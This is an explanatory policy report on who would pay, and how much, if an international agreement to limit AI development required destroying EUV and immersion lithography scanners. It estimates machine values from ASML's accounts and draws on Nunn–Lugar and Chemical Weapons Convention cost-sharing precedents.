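# Paying for the destruction of chipmaking scanners under an arms-control agreement

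## What would be scrapped, and why someone has to pay

Lithography scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Every advanced chip passes through one many times during manufacture, and the largest AI systems run on the most advanced chips. Some researchers and campaigners fear that AI development is heading for catastrophe and want governments to limit it by international agreement. They would apply the limit through the chip supply chain, because very few firms can make the most advanced chips and only one sells the most advanced scanners. Such an agreement might require its members to destroy some of those scanners, and someone would then have to decide what the owners receive in return.

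No agreement in force requires the destruction of chipmaking scanners, so the evidence on how to pay for it comes from other fields and applies to scanners only by analogy. The two most important precedents are the Nunn–Lugar programme and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The US Congress began the Nunn–Lugar programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), in 1991 on the initiative of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It paid for securing and dismantling nuclear, chemical and other weapons in the former Soviet Union, and later in other countries. The CWC, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do.

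### The machines and their owners

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, often several dozen. For each layer, the fab (a chip factory, and loosely the firm that runs it) coats a wafer with light-sensitive film, and the scanner projects the pattern onto the film from a master plate called a mask. Other machines then etch away or add material following that pattern. The narrowest line a scanner can print is k × λ / NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of its light, NA is the numerical aperture of its optics (roughly the width of the cone of light they can gather), and k is a factor of about 0.3 that engineers have spent decades reducing.

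An immersion DUV scanner shines deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water, which raises its numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33. The ratio of wavelength to NA falls from 143 to 41 nanometres, so the EUV machine prints lines about three and a half times finer in a single exposure. "High-NA" EUV, the newest and most expensive type, raises NA to 0.55 and lowers the ratio to 25 nanometres. DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips if a fab splits one dense pattern across two or more exposures, as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has done, but this takes more machine time and spoils more wafers.

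ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV scanners. *Building the Pause Button*, a supply-chain guide by the campaign group PauseAI, puts their price at about 200 million dollars each, and ASML needs a Dutch government permit to export one. ASML also sells most of the world's immersion scanners, with Nikon of Japan well behind. The main buyer is the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan, followed by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Intel and Micron in the United States. All are listed companies that bought the machines with shareholders' and lenders' money.

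In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, the choice of which scanners to scrap would largely determine who bears the losses. Chinese fabs own immersion scanners but no ASML EUV scanners, because export controls have kept the company from delivering any. Scrapping only EUV scanners would therefore take machines from Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and their allies, but none from China. Scrapping immersion scanners too would affect Chinese fabs, but it would also remove a much larger stock of machines that mostly print ordinary chips.

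Scanners are dual-use in an unusually strict sense, because the same machine can print phone processors one day and AI chips the next. The pattern is on the mask, and the scanner prints whatever mask the operator loads. Nothing about a scanner marks it as an AI machine, and scrapping one to stop it from printing AI chips also stops it from printing every other kind.

### What the proposals would do to chipmaking equipment

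The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a grave threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body to carry out inspections. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes tools for lithography, etching, deposition, testing and packaging.

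Under Article VI of the draft, the technical body would monitor the plants that make AI chips and track every new chip until it is in a declared data centre. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop until it is. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but transfers of equipment for making them would need the consensus of the Council, and sales of either to non-members would normally be refused. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips that fabs make each year. Scher and colleagues treat the equipment more strictly than the chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while the capacity to make chips lasts much longer. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry inside the agreement and then leave.

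None of these measures would destroy a scanner. The closest clause covers plants that close or switch to other work. The technical body would oversee the change and stop monitoring the site once satisfied. The draft has a destruction procedure, with approved methods and a final certificate, but Article V applies it to AI chips that are broken, surplus or out of service.

Scher and colleagues considered going further, by decommissioning the world's AI chips and the supply chain behind them. They think a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to step in. They decided against it because they think monitoring can do the job and doubt that the longer warning is "clearly worth the cost" of shutting off all AI chips. Fabs also make chips for other uses, which helps explain the choice. An inspector can tell a finished AI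 chip from a phone chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, so a fab under inspection can keep making phone chips. Even their fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, would let fabs stay open for other products.

Other drafts from the same year stop at a similar point. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a "Chip Production Moratorium" that would pause the production of new AI chips worldwide. One measure is to deactivate particular fabs and confirm this with satellite images and electricity readings, and they see no technological hurdle to doing so. But an idle fab still has its scanners, and the paper lists reversibility among the considerations in designing a halt. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would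 put EUV and High-NA machines on an international register and set quotas for chip output. As a parallel they mention the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government used subsidies and penalties to make farmers grow less. That at least raises the idea of paying producers for output they give up.

Little published in 2026 covers this subject. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) surveys eight earlier proposals and sorts their measures into categories. Two of the proposals include export controls on fab equipment, two include production caps and three include fab inspections, but the survey has no category for destroying equipment. It also sets aside legal and commercial frictions, which would include any question of payment.

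*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher David Krueger, goes further and argues for getting rid of AI chips "and the factories that build them". Krueger suggests government buyouts to compensate the companies, and buybacks for people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up". He does not give a price, list the machines or say who would pay. He thinks consumers would lose little, since phones and laptops have hardly improved lately. A reader asked whether TSMC would have to shut entirely, and the essay does not settle which fabs could keep working or with which machines.

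Work from 2026 also discusses destruction as a threat. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the deterrent behind the plan would have to threaten the other side's fabs as well as its data centres. Nobody negotiates compensation for a deterrent strike, so this work offers little guidance on payment.

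An agreement might scrap scanners instead of switching them off because a country would take longer to rebuild them from nothing than to take them out of storage and reopen its fabs. That delay would give other countries more time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that tests Plan A, concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. But most proposals to limit AI envisage an end to the limits, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out, and a world that lifts its pause in 2040 will want its chip industry back. Judging by the published texts, negotiators therefore seem more likely to monitor or idle scanners than to scrap them. Scrapping becomes plausible if monitoring fails, or if the parties want a commitment that a later government cannot quickly undo. Idling would still raise the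 question of payment, because a sealed machine earns its owner nothing.

### Surplus weapons and working machines

Much of what Nunn–Lugar money dismantled was a burden to the states that held it. Missiles that a treaty had already ruled out still needed guards and maintenance. Nerve gas in ageing shells could leak and had no lawful buyer. The holders often lacked the money or facilities to dispose of these weapons safely, so a donor (a state or body that pays for destruction in another state) could win their agreement by paying for the work. The holders did lose the prestige and bargaining power that missiles gave them, and the uranium in warheads could be sold as reactor fuel, but they were not closing profitable businesses.

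A scanner in a working fab, by contrast, is expensive to give up. In an invented example, a fab bought ten EUV scanners three years ago for €200 million each, writes them off over five years and could replace them today for €240 million each. It has to earn €40 million a year from each machine, or about €110,000 a day, just to recover the purchase price over those five years, before paying for electricity and staff or making any profit. A donor's offer of free dismantling would cover almost none of this owner's loss.

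The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft also divide into those covering government property and those affecting private firms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Governments owned all of these ships and warheads. The precedents that affect private firms are mostly laws about what a firm may make or do, such as the American ban on ozone-depleting substances after the Montreal Protocol. For moving privately owned AI chips into monitored sites, Scher and colleagues cite the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

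The closest match to a scanner on their list is the chemical weapons production facility. CWC members declared 97 of these and have verifiably destroyed most of them. They were factories, and the convention even let states convert some to peaceful use. But the ban removed whatever value their main product had, whereas the chips a scanner helps make would still have buyers after the scanner was scrapped.

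### Three bills

Scrapping a scanner produces three separate bills, and a precedent for paying one of them proves little about the others.

The cost of dismantling covers shutting the machine down, taking it apart, destroying the most important parts (the mirrors and the light source in an EUV machine) and disposing of the waste. No treaty has yet required anyone to scrap a working EUV scanner, so there is no past cost to go by. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and reaches the fab in dozens of crates, so removing it is a serious job, but the cost seems unlikely to exceed a small fraction of the machine's price. Nerve gas, by contrast, was worth nothing, but destroying it safely took purpose-built plants and years of work.

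The machine bill covers what the owner loses. For the example fab, it could reach €2.4 billion on replacement cost alone, and much less or more on other measures, so valuation needs careful treatment. The bill may also extend beyond the scanners, because a fab without them has underused etching and deposition tools and customers whose orders it can no longer fill.

Verification costs include inspectors, records, certificates, and perhaps years of monitoring to check that no replacement is secretly brought in. Under the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council would pay for this through assessed contributions to the coalition's regular budget. The draft's article on chip production has no similar rule for covering the losses of a fab that has to stop work.

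The Nunn–Lugar program mostly paid for dismantling. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers dismantling and verification, and by default it charges the state that holds the weapons. Neither has had to cover the cost of machines on anything like this scale.

If a government ordered its fabs to scrap their scanners without compensation, shareholders and lenders would bear the loss, and the firms would have strong reason to fight the agreement before it was signed and delay complying afterwards. The problem would be worst in Taiwan, because TSMC runs more EUV scanners than any other firm and Taiwan's contested status makes it doubtful that it could join as an ordinary party. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections. But inspections are a fairly small burden on the host, whereas scrapping scanners would destroy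 a good part of Taiwan's most important industry, and its government would have to consent without a full say in the terms.

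## Working out what a scanner is worth

Estimating the machine bill starts with the price of a scanner. ASML negotiates prices with each customer and doesn't publish a price list, but its quarterly results show roughly how much it earns from each type of machine and how many it sells, which is enough to estimate an average price for each type.

### Prices in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026 ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is about €241 million each. The €4.1 billion is consistent with the company's accounts. ASML (2026) reported total sales of €11.66 billion, including €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned. The remaining €8.37 billion matches, after rounding, the €4.1 billion for EUV plus the €4.3 billion that Tom's Hardware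 gives for all other machines.

A High-NA machine among the 17 EUV scanners would raise their average price. Those 17, plus 85 DUV scanners and 19 machines of an older, coarser type, add up to the 121 systems ASML sold in the quarter, so any High-NA sale must be among the 17. ASML's *Transcript Investor Call* (2026) confirms one High-NA sale in the second quarter, but it is unclear whether there were any in the third. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of a High-NA machine at around €350 million. At that price, the other EUV scanners averaged €234 million if one of the 17 was High-NA, or €227 million if two were.

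The full-year forecast gives a similar estimate. ASML expects to ship about 65 ordinary EUV scanners in 2026 and to raise its EUV revenue by more than 45% from the €11.6 billion that Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives for 2025. That means at least €16.8 billion, or €259 million per ordinary machine if ASML sold no High-NA machines. Five High-NA sales would lower the figure to €232 million. An ordinary EUV scanner therefore costs between €225 million and €240 million, and the €240 million used in the example fab is at the top of that range.

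Press reports give very different prices. According to heise online, an ordinary EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million, which looks out of date. *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (trend, 2026) gives a price of about $400 million, which fits a High-NA machine much better than an ordinary one. Prices are also about to rise under a new scheme that ASML has negotiated with its main customers. ASML expects the first effects during 2027 and the full effect from 2028.

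Immersion DUV scanners cost about a third as much as EUV scanners. *ASML Q3 2025 slides* (2025) puts them at 52% of machine sales in that quarter, or about €2.9 billion for 38 scanners, which is €76 million each. A year later, ASML's sales of everything other than EUV came to €4.3 billion. Those sales included 45 immersion scanners, so their average price was at most €96 million, and less once the other machines are counted.

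### How many there are, and where

ASML sold roughly 300 EUV scanners between 2018 and the end of 2025, according to its yearly sales figures. Including deliveries so far in 2026, about 350 are probably in use. That estimate could be off by about 30 either way, because chipmakers may have retired some early machines and a few of the newest are still being assembled.

Most EUV scanners are in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC has in the past claimed to have about half of the world's EUV scanners, but South Korea may be catching up as memory makers use EUV for more layers. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's machine sales by value in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%. None of China's purchases were EUV scanners, so Taiwan and South Korea must have bought most of the 17 EUV scanners sold that quarter.

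Nobody outside the industry has an exact count of China's immersion scanners, but ASML's accounts allow an estimate for recent years. ASML (2026) reported total sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, including €8.2 billion from service and upgrades, which leaves about €24.5 billion for machines. EUV machines made up €11.6 billion of that and other types €12.9 billion. China's share of machine sales was 33% in 2025 and 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026). (The article calls these shares of units, but ASML reports regional shares by sales value.) China therefore spent about €8.1 billion on machines in 2025. None of that was for EUV, so China accounted for about 63% of ASML's non-EUV machine sales.

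ASML shipped about 130 immersion scanners in 2025. If China bought 63% of those too, it got about 80, or fewer if its fabs bought proportionally more of the cheaper dry DUV models. It spent slightly more in 2024, so a fair guess is about 150 immersion scanners over the two years. China had already been buying them for well over a decade and is still buying, so a total of 250 to 450 immersion scanners in the country seems plausible. Some of these belong to foreign firms, since Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory fabs there.

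### Book, replacement and income value

An accountant, a buyer and an investor would each value the same scanner differently. The value an owner can legally claim depends on the country and the treaty. A government could also ask owners to bid the amount they would accept. Any bid or legal claim will probably start from the accountant's, the buyer's or the investor's valuation.

The accountant uses book value:

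book value = price × (1 − age / life)

where life is the number of years over which the owner writes the machine off. For one scanner in the example fab this is €200 million × (1 − 3/5), or €80 million. The ten machines cost €2.0 billion and now have a book value of €0.8 billion.

Book value is easy to audit and costs the payer the least, but it depends on the owner's accounting policy. TSMC writes off its machines over five years, while Intel extended the depreciation period for its own from five years to eight in 2023. Depreciated over eight years instead of five, the same ten scanners would have a book value of €1.25 billion, over 50% more. After five years a scanner at TSMC would have no book value, even though an EUV scanner can work for much longer than that. A payment at book value would therefore give the least to the owner that writes off its machines fastest.

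Replacement value is what an equivalent machine would cost today. At €240 million each, the ten scanners come to €2.4 billion, three times their book value. But newer machines are faster, which makes it hard to settle what counts as equivalent. ASML's current model prints up to 230 wafers an hour, and the next, due in early 2027, will print up to 260. If the example fab's three-year-old machines print 160 an hour, seven new ones would do the work of the ten, and the replacement value would fall to about €1.7 billion. The owner could reply that it has paid for upgrades. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives increased upgrades of EUV machines in the field as one reason its service income grew, so a valuer would have to inspect each machine rather than go by its year of manufacture.

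Income value is the present value of the profit the machine would still earn:

income value = P₁/(1+r) + P₂/(1+r)² + … + Pₙ/(1+r)ⁿ

P₁ is the profit the machine earns next year, Pₙ is the profit in its last year of work, and r is the discount rate. The discount rate reflects both the return the owner could get elsewhere and the risk that the profit is never earned.

The following assumptions about the example fab are invented, but chosen to be plausible for a profitable advanced fab. Its ten scanners allow it to finish 20,000 wafers a month. Each wafer sells for €14,000, and 60% of the revenue is left after materials, energy, wages and other running costs. The fab then takes in about €3.4 billion a year and keeps about €2.0 billion of it. If the machines have seven good years left and the discount rate is 10%, €1 of profit a year over that period is worth €4.87 today.

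There are two defensible estimates of how much of that €2.0 billion profit the scanners earn, and they are very far apart. One is based on lithography's share of the cost of equipping an advanced fab, which is commonly a fifth to a quarter. If we attribute a quarter of the profit to the scanners, they earn €0.5 billion a year and their income value is €2.4 billion, which happens to equal their replacement value.

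The other answer is to count what the fab would lose without the scanners. Its other tools would stand idle, and it would lose the whole €2.0 billion a year. This gives an income value of €9.7 billion, four times the replacement value and twelve times the book value.

| How to value the ten scanners | Result |
|---|---|
| Price paid three years ago | €2.0 billion |
| Book value, five-year life | €0.8 billion |
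| Book value, eight-year life | €1.25 billion |
| Replacement value, ten new machines | €2.4 billion |
| Replacement value, equal output from seven new machines | €1.7 billion |
| Income value, scanners credited with a quarter of profit | €2.4 billion |
| Income value, whole profit of the fab | €9.7 billion |

The last figure falls to €5.7 billion with four years left and a discount rate of 15%, and rises to €13.4 billion with ten years and 8%. It also has to be reduced by whatever the owner can still get for everything else in the fab. If the scanners made up a quarter of the equipment cost, the other tools cost about €6 billion, and selling them for a third of that would cut the loss to about €7.7 billion.

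An owner who receives only the replacement value of the scanners has a further claim for idle tools, at least economically, but an owner who receives the full €9.7 billion does not, because that figure already includes the tools' profit. An agreement that left this vague would invite every owner to ask for both the full sum and compensation for idle tools.

### Why scarcity raises the value

In an ordinary market, a machine is rarely worth much more than the price of a new one. A bakery that loses an oven buys another, so its loss is the price of the oven plus a few days' sales. The loss doesn't include the bakery's later profits, because the owner will be earning those again next week.

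EUV scanners are an exception to this rule because nobody can get one quickly. In July 2026 ASML said that orders already covered nearly all of its planned output of ordinary EUV machines for 2027. By October the JPMorgan analyst Sandeep Deshpande, quoted in trend, thought 2027 had probably sold out, and ASML expected its planned supply to fall short of demand in 2028 as well. Some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into at least another 30% in 2028. Tom's Hardware puts this at about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

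A fab that lost its scanners today could therefore expect to wait about two years for new ones, even if the agreement allowed it to buy them. For the example fab, two years without profit would cost €3.5 billion in present value, and the new machines would add €2.0 billion, which is their €2.4 billion price discounted by two years. The total of about €5.5 billion is more than twice the price of replacing the scanners immediately. It slightly overstates the loss, because the owner would end up with newer machines. If the agreement banned replacement, as a scrapping agreement presumably would, the loss would continue for the rest of the machines' working lives and approach the €9.7 billion.

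In that last case, replacement value is the price of a machine the owner is not allowed to buy, so it understates the owner's loss. It is still useful to negotiators because both sides can check it against ASML's invoices.

Resale prices normally show what buyers will pay for a machine of a given age, but too few advanced scanners are resold for this to work. ASML sold 27 refurbished systems in 2025, compared with 300 new ones, and eight in the third quarter of 2026, with no breakdown by type or price. Refurbished machines are generally older DUV models. There are almost no public prices for used EUV scanners, partly because so few firms could use one and the seller would need an export permit to ship it abroad. Because new machines are sold out, a used scanner available this winter might sell for more than a new one delivered in 2028, but no sale has confirmed this.

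However, much of the present scarcity comes from AI. ASML says its customers' forecasts depend mainly on the size and duration of the AI investment they expect. An agreement strict enough to require scrapping scanners would presumably also reduce demand for AI chips, and so the profit a scanner can earn. If half of the example fab's €2.0 billion came from AI chips and no other customer took up the capacity, its whole-fab income value would fall from €9.7 billion to €4.9 billion.

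The date of the valuation could matter as much as the choice of measure. A valuation dated the day before governments announce the talks would reflect a seller's market. One dated after the agreement takes effect would be lower, because the agreement's restrictions would have reduced the value of the machines it destroyed. Owners will understandably argue for the earlier date, since otherwise a government could ban the main use of a machine and then pay for a machine with little use. But the earlier date also makes the public pay for an AI boom that might have ended anyway. A higher discount rate is one way to allow for that risk.

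### Three sizes of programme

The cost of a programme depends on how many scanners it covers, and the range of possible measures makes each total wide.

Compensation for the example fab would range from €0.8 billion at book value to €2.4 billion at replacement value, and up to €9.7 billion if it covered all the fab's lost profit. The fab is small by TSMC's standards. A site with forty EUV scanners would cost about four times as much on every measure.

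An agreement to scrap every EUV scanner in the world would cover about 350 machines. At €225 million to €240 million each, replacing them would cost around €80 billion. Their book value is much lower, between €25 billion and €30 billion, because ASML delivered many of them before 2023. ASML's EUV sales were about €8.3 billion in 2024 and €11.6 billion in 2025, and probably about €11 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Written off over five years, the machines sold in that period still have a book value of about €23 billion, and older ones add a few billion more. If every scanner supported as much profit as those in the example fab, the whole-fab figure for all of them would be about €340 billion.

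That last number should not be taken literally. It is based on the assumption that fabs depending on EUV together earn about €70 billion a year before the cost of equipment, and it leaves out what phone makers, carmakers and everyone else would lose if the most advanced chips disappeared. The other tools would also be hard to sell with every advanced fab selling at once, although fabs making older chips could use some of them.

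Immersion scanners in China are the hardest of the three to value. Export controls keep out the most advanced immersion models, so an average price of €50 million to €75 million seems fairer than the €76 million average for ASML's sales as a whole. At that price, replacing 250 to 450 machines would cost between €12 billion and €34 billion. Their book value would be about half that if the machines are, on average, half written off. If the whole-fab loss is four times the replacement value, as in the example, it would be between €50 billion and €135 billion. The true loss is probably lower, because fabs making ordinary chips earn thinner margins than TSMC, and some may earn too little to justify what they paid for the machines.

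These scanners may also be worth more to the Chinese government than the profit they earn their owners, so a price that a Chinese fab's shareholders would accept might be too low for the government. A Chinese fab that lost one of the restricted models could not lawfully get another from ASML at any price, and the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could tighten the rules further. Beijing has been paying to have chips made in China rather than imported, and commercial accounts do not show how much it values this.

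| Scope | Machines | Book value | Replacement value | Whole-fab loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example fab | 10 EUV | €0.8 billion | €2.4 billion | €9.7 billion |
| Every EUV scanner | about 350 | €25–30 billion | about €80 billion | up to €340 billion |
| Immersion scanners in China | 250–450 | €6–17 billion | €12–34 billion | up to €135 billion |

These losses can be compared with what chipmakers invest each year. ASML forecasts revenue that implies about €33 billion from machines in 2026, and trend reports an estimate that it holds 94% of the lithography market, so chipmakers are spending about €35 billion a year on lithography. If that is a fifth to a quarter of their equipment spending, they spend between €140 billion and €175 billion a year on all equipment, excluding buildings. Replacing every EUV scanner would cost about half of one year's equipment spending, and the whole-fab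 loss would be about two years' worth.

Replacing the scrapped machines would take years even if the money were available. ASML might reach an output of 110 EUV scanners a year in 2028. At that rate, it would need more than three years to make 350, even if none were delivered for expansion. For negotiators who want a long warning time, this delay is the reason to scrap the scanners.

ASML would also have a claim, although it owns none of these machines. Its service and upgrade business brought in €8.2 billion in 2025 and depends on the number of machines in use. A programme that paid only the fabs would leave ASML with a loss, and the programme would probably need ASML's engineers to take the scanners apart.

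Removing a scanner costs little compared with these sums. ASML does not publish a price for scrapping an EUV scanner, but the cost of installing one gives a rough upper limit. According to press accounts, about 250 engineers worked for around six months to assemble one of the first High-NA machines. Assuming each engineer costs €15,000 a month, that is about €22 million, or 6% of the machine's price. Taking apart an ordinary EUV scanner should need fewer people and less time, since nobody has to realign its mirrors afterwards. A range of €5 million to €20 million per scanner seems reasonable, including disposing of its parts and protecting the surrounding cleanroom. That is between €50 million and €200 million for the example fab, and between €2 billion and €7 billion for all the EUV scanners in the world.

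## Deciding which governments pay

Even a small scrapping programme would cost billions of euros, and the governments that agreed to it would need a rule for dividing the bill. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state that holds the weapons pays to destroy them. Since the convention took effect in 1997, though, several of these states have been unable or unwilling to pay in full, and other governments have made up the difference.

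### The rule that the possessor pays

Under paragraph 16 of the OPCW's *Article IV*, each member pays for destroying the chemical weapons it has a duty to destroy. It also pays for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council, an elected body of 41 members, decides otherwise. Article V(19) applies the same rule to the factories that made the weapons. Kelle (2007), in *From Paper to Reality*, calls this the "possessor pays" principle. Article IV lets the Council make exceptions only for the cost of verification, not for the cost of destruction.

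Article IV also offers a cheaper arrangement to states that already inspect each other. If two members have their own verification agreement and the Council considers it adequate, the OPCW carries out only complementary checks. All members share the cost of those checks according to the UN scale of assessments, the formula that divides the UN budget among its members. If Washington and Beijing agreed to inspect each other's fabs, they could use the same arrangement, and other countries would share only the cost of a small international team.

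The main rule is harder to apply to scanners than to nerve gas. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers weapons that a state owns and weapons in any place under its control, and these were nearly always the same weapons. But TSMC has EUV scanners in Arizona, and Samsung and SK Hynix have immersion scanners in China. If location decides who pays, the United States would pay for TSMC's Arizona scanners and China for the Korean firms' scanners, whereas Taiwan and South Korea would pay if the owner's nationality decides. Location seems easier to apply, because only the host government can let inspectors in and order a machine switched off.

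The large possessor states accepted the rule but argued over what it covered. According to Kelle, the United States and Russia both tried to minimise the inspection costs they had to refund to the OPCW, and the members argued through their first three annual conferences about what counted as an inspector's salary. They agreed to calculate a daily rate by dividing the annual salary by 365, although no inspector works every day of the year. For a hypothetical salary of €73,000, that gives €200 a day, whereas dividing by 220 working days would give €332. All members covered the difference through the OPCW's regular budget. Kelle considers these sums almost negligible compared with the cost of destruction. A scanner agreement could avoid this argument by specifying a daily rate.

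### Weapons left abroad, and states that said they could not pay

Japan's army left large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. The CWC requires the state that abandoned such weapons to supply the money, experts and facilities for destroying them, while the host supplies "appropriate cooperation". The Government of Japan's *Japan’s Efforts and Progress on the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2023) puts Japan's spending at about €3.1 billion up to the end of fiscal 2021, with another €488 million budgeted for 2022. By April 2023 Japan had destroyed 65,894 of the 98,293 weapons declared so far. Together, these sums come to roughly €54,000 per weapon destroyed, although some of the money paid for plants that will also destroy the rest.

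China was still dissatisfied at the OPCW's conference in November 2025, where its delegation complained of "inadequate investment" and pointed out that Japan's deadline had slipped four times, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). Japan's spending had fallen by 6.8% that year. China has good reason to want the shells gone, but because it pays for none of the work, it has no reason to accept a cheaper or slower programme. A government would likewise have little reason to question its firms' claims if other countries paid the full cost of the scanners its fabs lost.

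Syria joined the CWC in 2013, during its civil war, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. In *Statement Delivered by Mr Husamuddin Alla* (2013), its assistant foreign minister told the Executive Council that economic difficulties and sanctions left Syria unable to pay for destruction, verification or inspection. In response, the Council asked the Director-General to set up a trust fund for destroying the chemicals abroad and invited voluntary contributions (OPCW, *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, 2013). The decision records that Syria "has informed States Parties" of its inability to pay, but includes no test of whether this was true.

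Money came in slowly. In the OPCW's October 2013 *Request from the Director-General to States Parties for Voluntary Contributions*, the Director-General reported €7.3 million from five states for inspection and could not yet estimate the cost of destruction. Later that month the fund held only €4 million, according to Firstpost, an Indian news site citing a document seen by Reuters. By 31 January 2014, two months before the deadline for destroying the most dangerous chemicals, governments had promised or paid about $86 million to three trust funds, but only $36 million, or 42%, had arrived, according to accounts from the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014).

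Help in kind mattered at least as much as money. The United States provided a ship to neutralise the worst chemicals at sea, Denmark and Norway provided cargo vessels, and Germany agreed to dispose of about 370 tons of the resulting waste. The Council protected these helpers from the possessor-pays rule. Syria kept legal ownership of the chemicals until they were destroyed, and states that transported or destroyed them did not take on a possessor's obligations. A scanner agreement would need a similar clause if ASML shipped machines back to the Netherlands to take them apart. Otherwise the Dutch government might become liable for them.

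Alla also asked for permission to convert twelve weapons plants to civilian use, because Syria would lose buildings and jobs if they were destroyed. Of the CWC possessors in these cases, Syria came closest to making the complaint a fab owner would make. The OPCW later verified the destruction of every production facility Syria had declared, including these twelve.

The Council added that its 2013 decision created no precedent. In October 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, it made a similar decision. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) called on members "in a position to do so" to help Syria with funding and equipment, and again stated that it set no precedent. Contributions continue, though some are small. In March 2026 Japan gave €110,429 to the trust fund for Syria, as the Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands (2026) announced.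 Any future possessor that says it cannot pay can cite both decisions, despite the disclaimers.

Albania and Libya had smaller stocks and also received foreign help. Albania found 16 tons of chemical weapons and declared them in 2003. The United States paid for their destruction through the Nunn–Lugar programme, approving about $20 million in 2004. This was the programme's first use outside the former Soviet Union. According to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), Albania still missed its April 2007 deadline by a few months, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. In 2006 Libya accepted an American offer to pay most of its costs, but it cancelled the contract the next year and managed the destruction itself. In 2011 a heating unit at its disposal station broke down, and UN sanctions kept Libya from importing parts.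 It resumed work in 2013, and in 2016 a Danish ship took its last chemicals to Germany for destruction.

In 2011, Libya was held back more by a lack of permission to import parts than by a lack of money. Scrapping immersion scanners in China could face a similar problem, because American and Dutch export controls restrict the parts and services that foreign firms may supply to Chinese fabs. Whoever paid for the work would also need licences for the engineers.

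### Russia and the plant at Shchuch'ye

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the largest stockpile in the world, and ratified the CWC in November 1997. The convention made Russia responsible for the whole cost of destruction, but Russia joined expecting foreign help. The wording of the parliamentary vote reflected President Boris Yeltsin's pledge to find about 20% of the money abroad. Russian officials assumed a foreign share of 20–25%, or roughly $1 billion of an estimated $3.7 billion (Khripunov and Parshall, 1999, *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction*). The unofficial estimate later rose to $8 billion. In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble in a financial crisis, and its spending on destruction fell far behind schedule.

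Russia was short of money, but donors also doubted that it was trying. Tucker's *Russia's New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2001) describes three years of inaction after Russia ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, caused partly by the financial crisis and partly by infighting among government departments. Russia could not afford the programme without foreign aid, and foreign governments would not give much until Russia committed its own money.

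The largest offer came from the United States, which agreed in 1996 to provide $888 million over ten years for a plant at Shchuch'ye in western Siberia. A depot there held 5,460 tonnes of nerve agent in shells and warheads, and Senator Lugar warned that a thief could carry three of the smallest shells in a briefcase. American officials had wanted to start at a depot with better roads, power and labour, where the weapons were more dangerous to the United States, but Russia chose Shchuch'ye. In the Arms Control Association's *Funding CW Demilitarization in Russia*, Harold Smith, who oversaw the work at the Pentagon until 1998, suggests that if the Americans were paying for one site, Moscow may have preferred the one that needed the most infrastructure, since the infrastructure would stay behind. He also thinks Russia may simply have wanted to keep an untested process far from large towns.

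The United States paid for everything inside the plant's fence, and for the industrial services outside it that the plant needed, including a waste site. Russia paid for housing, water, gas and whatever else the local community was to get. Khripunov and Parshall put the American share at about $750 million and the Russian share at $240 million. By 2001 Tucker put Russia's infrastructure work alone at $300–400 million. A physical boundary is a good way to divide costs because neither side can dispute where it runs. At a fab, the equivalent boundary would be the cleanroom wall, and the host government would be responsible for laid-off workers and the town outside.

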